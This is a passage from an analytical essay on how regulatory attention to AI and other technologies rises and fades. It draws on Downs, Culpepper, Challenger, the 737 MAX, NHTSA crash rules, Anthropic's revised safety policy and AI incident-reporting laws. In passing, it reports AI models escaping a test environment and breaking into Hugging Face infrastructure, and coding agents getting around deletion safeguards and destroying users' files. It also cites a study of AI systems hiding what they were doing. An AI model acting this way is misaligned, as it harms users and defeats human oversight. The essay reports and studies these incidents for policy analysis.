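Officials responded quickly. In mid-October the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry that began in the summer. The FTC reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, and it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The European Commission questioned both companies about how they contain and test their models. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

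By then members of Congress had also put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm outsiders. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

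This is strong evidence that attention can move beyond the harms on which it first settled. After years of stories about deepfakes and biased software, officials still turned to the capabilities that experts had ranked among the most dangerous. It took real break-ins to prompt this response, but officials didn't wait for a catastrophe. The known damage was small compared with what such models might do.

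The legal powers officials used were older than the problem. The FTC opened its inquiry under consumer protection law, which forbids unfair or deceptive practices. Investigators can use it to ask whether a company misled customers about safety, but a business that an AI model has hacked may never have been a customer. In Europe, The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers thought the AI Act's research exemption covered the tests. In both cases officials' attention shifted within months, while the law available to them still reflected earlier concerns. The events of 2026 are better evidence for this weaker form of lock-in than for the one usually claimed.

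### Are the early concerns really lesser?

Many of the harms that supposedly distracted lawmakers are grave. Fake sexual images, including those of children, are severe by every criterion, and a suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot can't be undone.

The experts' ranking doesn't show that these harms are minor either. On Saeri and colleagues' scale, one to 99 deaths counted as "substantial" harm, the middle of five levels, and the line between "severe" and "catastrophic" was a million deaths. A scale that extends that far will place a few dozen deaths well below the top. It measures harm to society as a whole, and a parent or a prosecutor has good reason to use a different one.

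The list of 24 risks also splits these harms across categories. It puts child abuse material under toxic content, but "humiliating or sexual imagery" under fraud and manipulation. A suicide that a chatbot encouraged could count as toxic content, over-reliance or both. A low count for toxic content therefore doesn't prove that lawmakers neglected abuse, and a low severity score for over-reliance doesn't mean that experts discounted the deaths.

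Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the lock-in claim on different grounds. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argued that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed society greatly, but over decades, as people and organisations learned to use them. They expected AI to follow the same course and to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous, leaving time to correct failures. They considered a catastrophe caused by a misaligned superintelligence too speculative to justify drastic policies, and gave more weight to bias, job losses, surveillance and the concentration of power.

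They also argued that many defences work best at the point of use. When a model is asked to write a persuasive email, the request doesn't show whether it is for marketing or fraud, but an email provider can look at the sender, the link and the thousands of identical copies. If they are right, most protection should come from laws about particular uses, and the EU's original proposal was closer to the right design than its critics allow. Early attention to ordinary harms would then be a sensible start and would not lock in an error.

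Their position has since shifted somewhat. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan called AI transformative, expected its abilities to keep improving quickly and took seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They still argued that the speed at which people and organisations change would determine how quickly AI affects society, and they called society's resilience the most neglected defence.

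The break-ins of 2026 are a difficult case for both sides. People who see AI as normal technology can point out that a faulty internet connection made the tests go wrong, which ordinary security practice should have prevented. People who disagree can reply that the models attacked real companies while still in testing, so slow adoption didn't protect those companies, and a law covering only customers' use of AI would have taken effect too late.

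## What happens to oversight when attention falls?

Officials responded to the break-ins of 2026 while the break-ins were still news. The consequence claim is that oversight will weaken once people lose interest. Downs thought agencies created during a burst of concern mostly survive it, but an agency can survive and still check less than it used to. Companies' own safety checks can also weaken without anyone outside noticing.

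### Agencies outlast public interest

Peters and Hogwood tested Downs's account on the US federal government. They used an official directory, the *US Government Manual*, to record 2,071 changes in the government's structure from March 1933 to July 1982. They distinguished between founding an organisation, replacing one with another that had a similar task, and abolishing one without a replacement.

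Government activity in almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, such as the 1940s for defence and the 1970s for the environment. Peters and Hogwood compared these peaks with public concern, using 79 Gallup polls that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. Activity peaked in the same decade as public concern in seven of 12 policy areas, and in the decade after in four. Welfare was the only area where government activity peaked first.

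After a peak, the government mostly reorganised what it had built. The totals in Peters and Hogwood's tables imply that only about 15 per cent of all events were abolitions without a replacement.

They also reported that activity was on average 66 per cent higher after a peak than before it, which would support Downs's view that problems get more effort once they have been through the cycle. This result is weaker than it looks because their "1930s" covers less than seven years, their "1970s" runs until mid-1982, and they left housing out of the list of areas that showed the increase. The table below gives their counts per year in each period for the five areas whose activity peaked in the 1940s or 1960s.

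| Policy area | Peak decade | Events per year before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | 1940s | 1.9 | 25.0 | 4.6 |
| International affairs | 1940s | 1.0 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Housing and urban affairs | 1940s | 2.3 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Welfare | 1960s | 1.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Transportation | 1960s | 2.2 | 3.7 | 1.8 |

Activity was higher after the peak in three areas and lower in two, so the evidence that agencies persist is stronger than the evidence that they stay busier than before.

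Even a busy period of reorganisation may involve very little checking. Peters and Hogwood conceded that a government can reorganise its offices without changing what they do, and they did not measure budgets, inspections or penalties. Judging by their findings, the EU's AI Office, founded in 2024 when concern was high, will probably still exist in some form in ten years, but we can't infer from them how many models it will examine.

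### Quiet politics

An agency can also keep its staff while its rules get weaker. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, the political scientist Pepper Culpepper (2011) studied the rules on company takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Few voters follow this subject, and the rules generally matched what managers wanted, not what elected officials or mass parties wanted (summarized in *Quiet politics*, 2011). His closing chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, concludes that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". Culpepper attributed the managers' success to their lobbying capacity and legislators' deference to them, more than to campaign donations.

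American Affairs describes a similar finding about lobbying. Mark Smith studied more than 2,000 issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a position, and found that the Chamber, one of the country's biggest spenders on lobbying, tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side.

But publicity doesn't always hurt business. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) discusses two Swiss referendums that attracted wide interest. Business lost one on executive pay but won another on inheritance tax after persuading voters that the tax would kill small and medium-sized firms. Culpepper also notes that Danish trade unions have used quiet politics to their advantage. And some issues may be quiet because most people have little at stake, in which case a win for business harms the public less than the theory implies.

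The theory predicts that AI companies will get their way most often on technical details, such as which accidents they must report or how they test a model, and least often on subjects that voters follow, such as children's use of chatbots. Legislators who depend on these companies to explain how models work may be especially likely to defer to them on the details.

### Fire alarms and police patrols

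The way overseers find problems affects how much their oversight depends on attention. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, compared two ways the US Congress supervises federal agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators examine an agency's work on their own initiative, looking for violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, they give citizens and interest groups ways to complain, and step in when somebody does. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress seemed to neglect oversight mainly because it preferred fire alarms, which save legislators time and direct them to problems that voters care about.

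Fire-alarm oversight works only if somebody knows about the harm, can report it and gets an answer. The person complaining may also have a motive to exaggerate. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) examines when legislators can learn something reliable from such reports.

News coverage helps alarms work, because victims learn from it what to look for and officials become reluctant to ignore their complaints. Patrols don't need complaints, but they also depend on attention, although less directly, because a legislature that has lost interest can cut their budget.

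Warnings about a familiar technology can still prompt action. In 2025 school officials in Austin, Texas, complained that Waymo's cars were illegally passing stopped school buses. Cameras on the buses had recorded the violations. Waymo changed its software, but reports of violations continued. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reported in November that federal regulators were investigating nearly 2,900 robotaxis to see whether the fix had worked. Crash reports alone would not have revealed the problem, because a car can illegally pass a bus without hitting anyone.

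### Normalisation of deviance

A company's own staff may be the only people able to notice a warning, and they can get used to it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

After the second space shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eroded a rubber ring sealing a joint in one of the booster rockets. The design allowed for no erosion, but after investigating they judged the risk acceptable and recorded their reasons. Later flights came back with similar or worse damage, and each safe return seemed to show that the rings could withstand it. Officials eventually claimed a safety factor of three, because one ring had eroded to only a third of the depth at which rings failed in a test. The physicist Richard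 Feynman, who served on the commission of inquiry, objected that the rings were never supposed to erode, so the erosion was a sign that something was wrong.

Vaughan found that the engineers had mostly followed NASA's procedures. An outsider seeing the damage for the first time in 1985 might have been alarmed, but the engineers had come to accept it one flight at a time. Press attention doesn't necessarily prevent this gradual acceptance, because reporters rarely see the evidence.

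By analogy, if an AI company sees a worrying test result, releases the model anyway and nothing bad happens, it may treat the same result as normal next time. One small change at Anthropic resembles this. Its first safety policy required it to evaluate models every three months. According to Anthropic's history of the policy (2026), it completed a round of tests three days late in 2024 and then extended the interval to six months. The company said the short interval had led to rushed tests, which is plausible. To tell whether the change was a sensible correction or a lowered standard, we would need to know whether the later tests were more thorough.

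On another occasion, Anthropic responded to a warning by checking more, the opposite of what Vaughan found at NASA. In February 2026 it said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It had already promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

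### Changes too small to trigger a review

Some regulators examine a new product thoroughly but give a modified version of a familiar one a narrower review. This saves a lot of pointless work, but a series of modest changes can produce something very different from the product the regulator first approved.

The Boeing 737 MAX is a well-documented example. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the first 737 in 1967. FAA rules let a manufacturer that changes a design apply to amend the existing certificate. The FAA then concentrates on the changes, and unaffected parts can meet older standards. Boeing used this route for the MAX, which the FAA approved in March 2017.

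1. Boeing fitted larger engines, further forward and higher than before. In some steep manoeuvres they made the nose tend to rise.
2. To make the MAX handle like earlier 737s, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving part of the tail. At first it was meant for rare high-speed manoeuvres. It needed readings from two kinds of sensor to activate, and it could move the tail by no more than 0.6 degrees at a time.
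3. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where test pilots had found a similar problem. It raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped one of the two sensor conditions. A single faulty sensor could now activate the software repeatedly.
4. The safety assessment Boeing had given the FAA still listed the limit as 0.6 degrees.
5. Boeing asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. Pilots of the previous 737 could switch to the MAX after a short computer course, without simulator training.

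Faulty sensor readings activated MCAS on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and on another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. An international panel of aviation regulators later criticised the FAA's process for not considering how the changes affected the whole aircraft, and recommended that it do so.

The amended certificate was one of several causes. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. The FAA had also delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees. But the amendment process gave Boeing a strong reason to present the MAX as a familiar aircraft, since anything that looked new could bring more review and training.

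Whether small changes escape review depends heavily on which earlier version the regulator compares each new one with. Suppose it reviews a product only when capability has risen by at least 25 per cent, and each version is 20 per cent more capable than the one before. If the regulator compares each version with the previous one, it never reviews the product, even though five new versions make it about 2.5 times as capable. If it compares each version with the last one it reviewed, the second new version triggers a review because it is 44 per cent more capable.

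### When do AI developers review a model again?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, requires risk analyses both on a schedule and in response to new capabilities. The company must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. Releasing a model without an analysis doesn't change the point of comparison, so small improvements should eventually add up to a significant one and require a new analysis.

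But Anthropic decides what counts as significant. A brief analysis in a system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model, can be enough to move the point of comparison. If each analysis relied on the one before it, small changes could add up without anyone reassessing them together.

A regular reporting schedule is a safeguard against this. Anthropic promises in its policy, "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months", and each report must cover every model the company has released to the public, including older ones. The August *Risk Report* (2026) was one of these.

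The requirement for outside review is much narrower. It applies when a report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably caused the pace of AI progress to double. Anthropic measures that doubling against the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI contributed much to the research, so the baseline doesn't rise as people get used to faster progress. A trust that elects most of Anthropic's board can also request an outside review at any time.

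The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also combines the two approaches. Companies that sign it must assess a model's systemic risks before putting it on the market. They must update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, but they don't have to update a report if the model hasn't changed or they are about to release a more capable one. They can also skip using independent outside evaluators if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

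This is closer to the FAA's treatment of modified aircraft. But the reference model must either have gone through the full assessment or have been on the market before the code appeared, so a company can't build a long chain of models that each rely on the one before. The exception for older models is the weaker part, since some of them may never have been assessed as thoroughly.

California's 2025 law on frontier models ties oversight more closely to new or modified models. A large developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The developer must also review its general safety framework every year, but that is different from retesting every model.

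So none of these texts makes novelty the only reason for a review. A more common weakness is that the developer judges whether a change is large enough to matter. Even a review that starts promptly can also finish too late to cover the most powerful models. In the announcement of its new policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that studies of biological risk take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

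### The crash-reporting order

The rules on reporting crashes of automated vehicles offer a test of these theories, because they became looser as the vehicles became more common. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, issued its standing order on crash reporting in 2021. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on 16 June 2025 and covers both automated driving systems, such as Waymo's, and driver-assistance systems that steer and brake but need a person to stay alert.

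| | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Crash that kills someone or sends them to hospital | Report within one day and update within ten | Report within five days |
| Minor crash of an automated vehicle | Report every crash | Report if damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the vehicle hit something or crashed alone |
| Driver-assistance crash in which a vehicle only needed towing | Report | No report |
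| Month with no crashes to report | Confirm that there were none | No report |
| Crash involving several companies | Each company reports | One report is usually enough |

NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* estimate that companies will spend 19,208 hours a year on reporting, down 39 per cent from 31,319. Part of the fall comes from better estimates and companies' greater experience with the forms, not from weaker requirements.

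NHTSA had reasonable arguments for some of the changes. Its staff often didn't follow up on one-day reports for several days, and companies usually contacted the agency directly about the most notable crashes. Duplicate reports sometimes confused investigators. But the agency was also trying to help the industry. FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) quotes NHTSA's chief counsel as saying that the reforms would make America "a more welcoming environment" for new automotive technology.

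The change also makes the crash record harder to interpret. Going by Mengesha and colleagues' figures, reported crashes per million miles fell between 2024 and 2025. But for the second half of 2025, companies reported under the narrower rules, which let them leave out a minor crash in which another vehicle bumped into theirs. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from the change in reporting. Counting only crashes serious enough to qualify under both sets of rules would give a fairer comparison.

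Declining attention is a poor explanation for the looser rules, because news reports of harm involving self-driving cars had probably become more common. The rules were also loosened in the first months of an administration that wanted less regulation, which could explain the change regardless of news coverage.

Oversight did not weaken everywhere. In May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into the driverless-car company Avride after 16 crashes, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. The only injury the report describes was minor, yet Avride recalled 223 vehicles in August. In July NHTSA demanded that companies keep their cars from blocking ambulances and driving into emergency scenes, according to Popa's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* (2026). The government was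 also working in July on new safety requirements for how these vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

This mixture fits quiet politics better than a general decay of oversight. The government relaxed reporting deadlines and damage thresholds, which few voters know about, while pressing companies over ambulances and school buses. When NHTSA asked for comments on renewing the reporting requirement in March 2026, it received 14, including one from the consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026). Most supported a three-year extension but wanted changes, and the agency kept the order as it was.

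Still, the Avride case doesn't fit quiet politics very well, since a series of mostly harmless crashes is not a high-profile issue. Showing that companies won because few people were watching would require evidence of what they asked for in 2025, what they got, and how they fared on similar requests that drew more publicity.

### Anthropic's withdrawn commitments

Anthropic's decision to give up its main safety promise is harder to explain by people no longer watching. The company's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, set out the safeguards it would need before its models reached certain levels of capability. If its safeguards fell behind, the policy required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The commitment covered deployment as well as development,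 according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with weaker promises. It now commits to delaying development or deployment as needed in two cases. The first is if it has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The second is if all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures and its own are worse. Otherwise it says it would "strongly consider" pausing but does not commit to it.

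Anthropic gave three reasons: its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company acting alone might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. It also argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made little sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

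Polls and incident counts both suggest that attention to AI was high at the time, and the decision made news. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi cited a critical Wall Street Journal article and wrote that many people who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word.

Quiet politics doesn't explain the withdrawal either. In Culpepper's account, publicity weakens business because politicians fear voters, but no politician had a vote on Anthropic's policy. Its board could approve the change after consulting the trust. Critics could damage Anthropic's reputation but couldn't keep the old commitment in force. The withdrawal fits Downs's third stage better, when people discover what a solution would cost, although here a company faced the cost while the public was still worried.

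A company's promise to restrain itself was never oversight by outsiders, so the new policy isn't simply a loss of oversight. The regular risk reports give the public more information than before, which could make outside scrutiny easier. But they don't replace a promise to stop, because readers may learn that a risk is high without being able to do anything about it.

Nine months later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models anyway, so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the decision on 30 November in an essay that also proposed principles for AI legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and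 the societies that govern it.

The pause shows that a company can drop a commitment and still act as it had promised. Public pressure may have contributed, since the pause came after the break-ins, the FTC's subpoenas and months of criticism, but Anthropic could also have acted on what it knew about its own models. The company can end the pause whenever it chooses, unless one of the conditions in its policy applies.

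## What keeps oversight working once a technology is no longer news?

A pause that a company can end at will is a weak safeguard, and the public may turn its attention elsewhere. Some checks depend less on company goodwill or public concern. Legislators can require companies to report harms, researchers can compare harms with how much the technology is used, and regulators can schedule reviews in advance.

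### Mandatory reporting

A legal duty to report keeps information arriving after journalists lose interest, as California's crash records show. Voluntary catalogues lack this protection. Agarwal and Nene noted in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) that the AI Incident Database offered no incentive to report. By May 2024, four named people had submitted about half of its 657 incidents, so submissions could have fallen sharply if those four had stopped.

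The main laws that now require AI companies to report incidents are the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The AI Act contains two separate duties. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, and Article 55 covers general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. This is how the duties stood in December 2026:

| | AI Act, Article 73 | AI Act, Article 55 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
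| Who reports | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers of models with systemic risk | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models |
| What they report | Deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | Much the same, plus serious security breaches under the code of practice | Injuries or deaths after a loss of control or theft of a model; catastrophes; some deception by models | Nearly the same as California |
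| Who receives it | National authorities | The EU's AI Office | The state's emergency office | An office in the financial regulator |
| Deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is at risk |
| What the public sees | No duty to publish reports | No duty to publish reports | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 |
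| Status | High-risk rules postponed | In force since August 2025 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Illinois has also passed a frontier law that includes incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Article 73, the European duty with the widest reach, is also the furthest from working in practice. It applies only to high-risk systems. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed the rules for those systems, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Article 73 probably has little practical force before those dates.

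The American laws set a high bar. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and California's definition is almost identical:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real. The law means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, in which a model helped make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control.
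- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under the statute, an intrusion that injures nobody and costs less than $1 billion must be reported only if the model also deceived its developer in the way described above. In August, OpenAI itself asked the state to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks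 for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

In Europe, OpenAI did inform the AI Office. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones. The Act's exemption for testing before release, for example, could let a similar incident go unreported. The Commission's inquiry, which Euronews first reported in October in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), may soon require officials to decide how far the exemption goes.

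Many ordinary harms fall outside all three laws. A fraudster who clones a pensioner's voice with a small open-source tool is not a developer, and the tool is probably neither a high-risk system nor a frontier model. The same is true of a teenager who uses a free app to make fake sexual images of a classmate. If face recognition leads to a wrongful arrest in Detroit, the American laws don't apply because the software isn't a frontier model, and the European law doesn't apply because the arrest happened outside Europe. A suicide linked to a chatbot could be a serious incident under the AI Act, but under the American definitions a single death counts only if someone stole or tampered with the model, or if its developer lost control of it.

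Deception of users is another gap, since the American laws count only deception aimed at the developer. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected 183,420 transcripts of AI conversations and sessions that people had posted on X. They identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 in which an AI system appeared to pursue a goal its user hadn't wanted, to hide what it was doing, or both. Some coding agents got around safeguards against deleting files and destroyed important ones. A user who loses files this way may complain online, but SB 53 doesn't require the developer to report it to the state.

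The public will see almost nothing of the reports that companies do file. California and New York exempt them from public-records laws, and the yearly summaries must be anonymised and aggregated. Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help others do the same. But the states' reporting laws cover so few developers that a summary might give only the number of incidents. Outsiders can use public crash records to check a regulator's conclusions about driverless cars, but under these laws they will mostly have to trust the regulator.

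Oversight can fail when only officials see the reports, as happened with medical devices in the United States. For about two decades the FDA let some manufacturers send it periodic summaries of problems it considered well known, instead of individual reports for its public database. Christina Jewett of Kaiser Health News revealed in March 2019 that the public database had received 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers in 2016, while nearly 10,000 reports of malfunctions had gone into a hidden one. Companies had kept reporting problems, but surgeons who checked the public database would have thought the staplers far more reliable than they were. The FDA ended the programme within months of Jewett's report.

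### Counting uses as well as harms

The number of incidents Shaffer Shane and colleagues found rose 4.9-fold from the first month of their study to the last, while posts discussing scheming by AI rose only 1.7-fold. Growing interest in the subject is therefore unlikely to explain the whole increase. But the use of AI agents was probably growing too, so the number of incidents should be measured relative to the amount of use.

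Mengesha and colleagues propose sorting each type of harm into one of four classes, according to whether exposure and harm per use are rising or falling. Each class calls for a different response.

| | Harm per use rising | Harm per use falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Escalating: investigate urgently and consider new rules | Mitigating: keep watching in case safeguards fail |
| **Exposure falling** | Concentrating: protect the people still exposed | Receding: continue with what is working |

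If the evidence is too poor to establish either trend, the harm is "unclassifiable". Knowing this can help officials decide which data to collect.

Mengesha and colleagues' worked example uses their estimates of how chatbots respond to Americans who seek support over suicide or self-harm. OpenAI had published an estimate that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users have conversations showing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this percentage to all chatbot users in the United States, whose weekly number they put at about 34 million in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.

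| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Exposure rose and harm per conversation fell, so the class is "mitigating". That word could mislead a busy official, because the number of harmful responses still rose by about 1.6 million. Mengesha and colleagues warn that the class does not measure the size of a harm, and they say people should read it alongside the estimates.

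The result is also uncertain. They assumed that each harm estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of two, and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, and drew many random values from those ranges. Their tool gave a 59 per cent chance that the harm was mitigating, a 32 per cent chance that it was unclassifiable and a 10 per cent chance that it was escalating. The method they describe should give about 82, 4 and 14 per cent respectively from those inputs, so the tool presumably allows for further uncertainty. Mitigating is the most likely class on both calculations, but escalating remains a real possibility.

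A less obvious weakness is that all of the estimated improvement comes from the last five months of 2025. Mengesha and colleagues put the share of harmful responses at about 60 per cent through July, 20 per cent in August and September, after OpenAI released GPT-5, and 8 per cent from October, after it updated the model. These figures rely on OpenAI's grading of its own models. If rival chatbots improved more slowly, the estimated total for 2025 is too low.

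The method works worst for deliberate harm. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers don't announce their attempts and victims rarely report the ones that fail. Even for accidental harm, the method depends on usage figures that companies can stop publishing. New York will require developers to publish which languages a model supports, but not how many people use it. A duty to disclose usage would require little extra work from companies, since they already keep these numbers, and would make incident counts easier to interpret.

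### Asking experts to declare a phase

Oversight still requires someone to interpret the incident data. In early 2026, a blog post on the AI Incident Database's site stated that deepfake fraud was "now a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian reported in a headline that such fraud was happening on an industrial scale, attributing the finding to a "study". Abraham and colleagues took this as a sign that the public wants authoritative statements about AI harms and that nobody has a sound procedure for making them.

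They propose borrowing one from public health, where officials declare what stage an epidemic has reached even though case counts are incomplete. Panels of specialists would study the incident data, along with whatever they know about how people use the technology, and place each type of harm in one of six phases:

1. No evidence that it has occurred.
2. Rare.
3. Expanding rapidly, without effective controls.
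4. Endemic and unmitigated, meaning that it persists at a high level.
5. Endemic and mitigated, meaning that it continues at a lower level and does less damage.
6. Rare and mitigated.

A harm can also return to an earlier phase, for example if a safeguard stops working. Officials might only monitor a rare harm but send investigators when one is spreading rapidly. The fourth phase is the most relevant to fading attention, because it covers harms so common that they have stopped being news. If a panel had to publish its verdict every year, reporters and legislators would have a reason to revisit such a harm without waiting for a shocking case.

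There is little evidence that panels would get it right. Abraham and colleagues stood in for a panel themselves when they assessed driverless cars in California, using only the news-based database and their own knowledge. They correctly identified Waymo's early tests, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. But they had already seen the official collision records, and the changes they identified were in the number of cars on the road, not in how dangerous each car was.

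Abraham and colleagues' deepfake example shows how much the choice of phase depends on judgement. The full six-phase rules put deepfakes in the "endemic and mitigated" phase, but the researchers chose "unmitigated" because they knew of no intervention that had reduced the risk at a structural level. A panel with ties to the industry could find an equally sensible reason to choose the milder label. Officials might then cut monitoring, and the resulting drop in reports would seem to prove the panel right. A panel would be easier to trust if it published the data, its members' interests and any dissenting votes.

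### Close scrutiny for a set period

Another approach is to decide in advance when scrutiny will loosen, instead of letting it fade. Britain has done this for medicines since the 1970s. The regulator marks some medicines with an inverted black triangle and asks doctors and patients to report every suspected side effect of them, however minor. For most established medicines, it asks doctors to report mainly serious reactions. The triangle usually stays for five years, but the regulator can keep it longer if questions remain. It can also add the triangle to an old medicine that gains a significantly different use or a new way of being taken.

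The scheme directs the most effort to the drugs about which least is known, since trials usually involve too few patients to reveal rare side effects. But marking a drug with a symbol doesn't ensure that doctors report reactions to it. Richard Martin and colleagues found in the BMJ in 1998 that British family doctors had sent the regulator only about a tenth of the reactions they suspected in patients taking newly marketed drugs. Five years is also a poor measure of experience with a drug, because one drug may reach millions of people in that time and another only a few hundred.

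In a Utah pilot, the amount of physician review depends on how many patients an AI system has prescribed for. Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026) that the system, from Nolla Health, can prescribe acne treatments from a short list of topical products to new patients without a doctor's visit. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews decisions after the system has made them. After that, a physician checks only a weekly sample.

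This is a form of police patrol, since the physician looks for mistakes without waiting for a complaint. Its early stages should catch common errors but could easily miss rare ones. If the system makes a dangerous mistake with one patient in 1,000, it has about a 10 per cent chance of making at least one among the first 100 patients, and about a 39 per cent chance among the first 500. Reviewers will most likely see 500 acceptable prescriptions and relax. That risk may be acceptable for acne creams, but the same schedule would be too short for blood thinners.

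A bigger problem is that software changes, so five hundred good decisions by one version may not show how a later version will behave. Suppose the system writes 1,000 prescriptions a week, a physician checks 20 of them, and an update causes errors in 1 per cent of cases. The weekly sample has about an 18 per cent chance of including an error. Finding one would take five or six weeks on average, and by then the system would have written about 55 wrong prescriptions.

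For a model that changes over time, a falling review schedule therefore works only if significant updates restart it, much as a new use can bring back a medicine's black triangle. If every small change restarted the schedule, a company that updates its model weekly would always be under full review. A less laborious check is to run each new version on past patients' records and have a physician examine the cases where its decision differs from the last fully reviewed version's. This wouldn't test how the model handles kinds of patients who aren't in those records, so some random checks would still be necessary.

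### Objections to standing oversight

Permanent checks cost money whether or not they find anything, and the expense is hardest on small developers. California and New York partly deal with this by reserving their heaviest duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million, though smaller frontier developers must also report critical incidents. Both states also keep costs down by requiring very few reports, which is why the Hugging Face break-in fell below California's reporting threshold.

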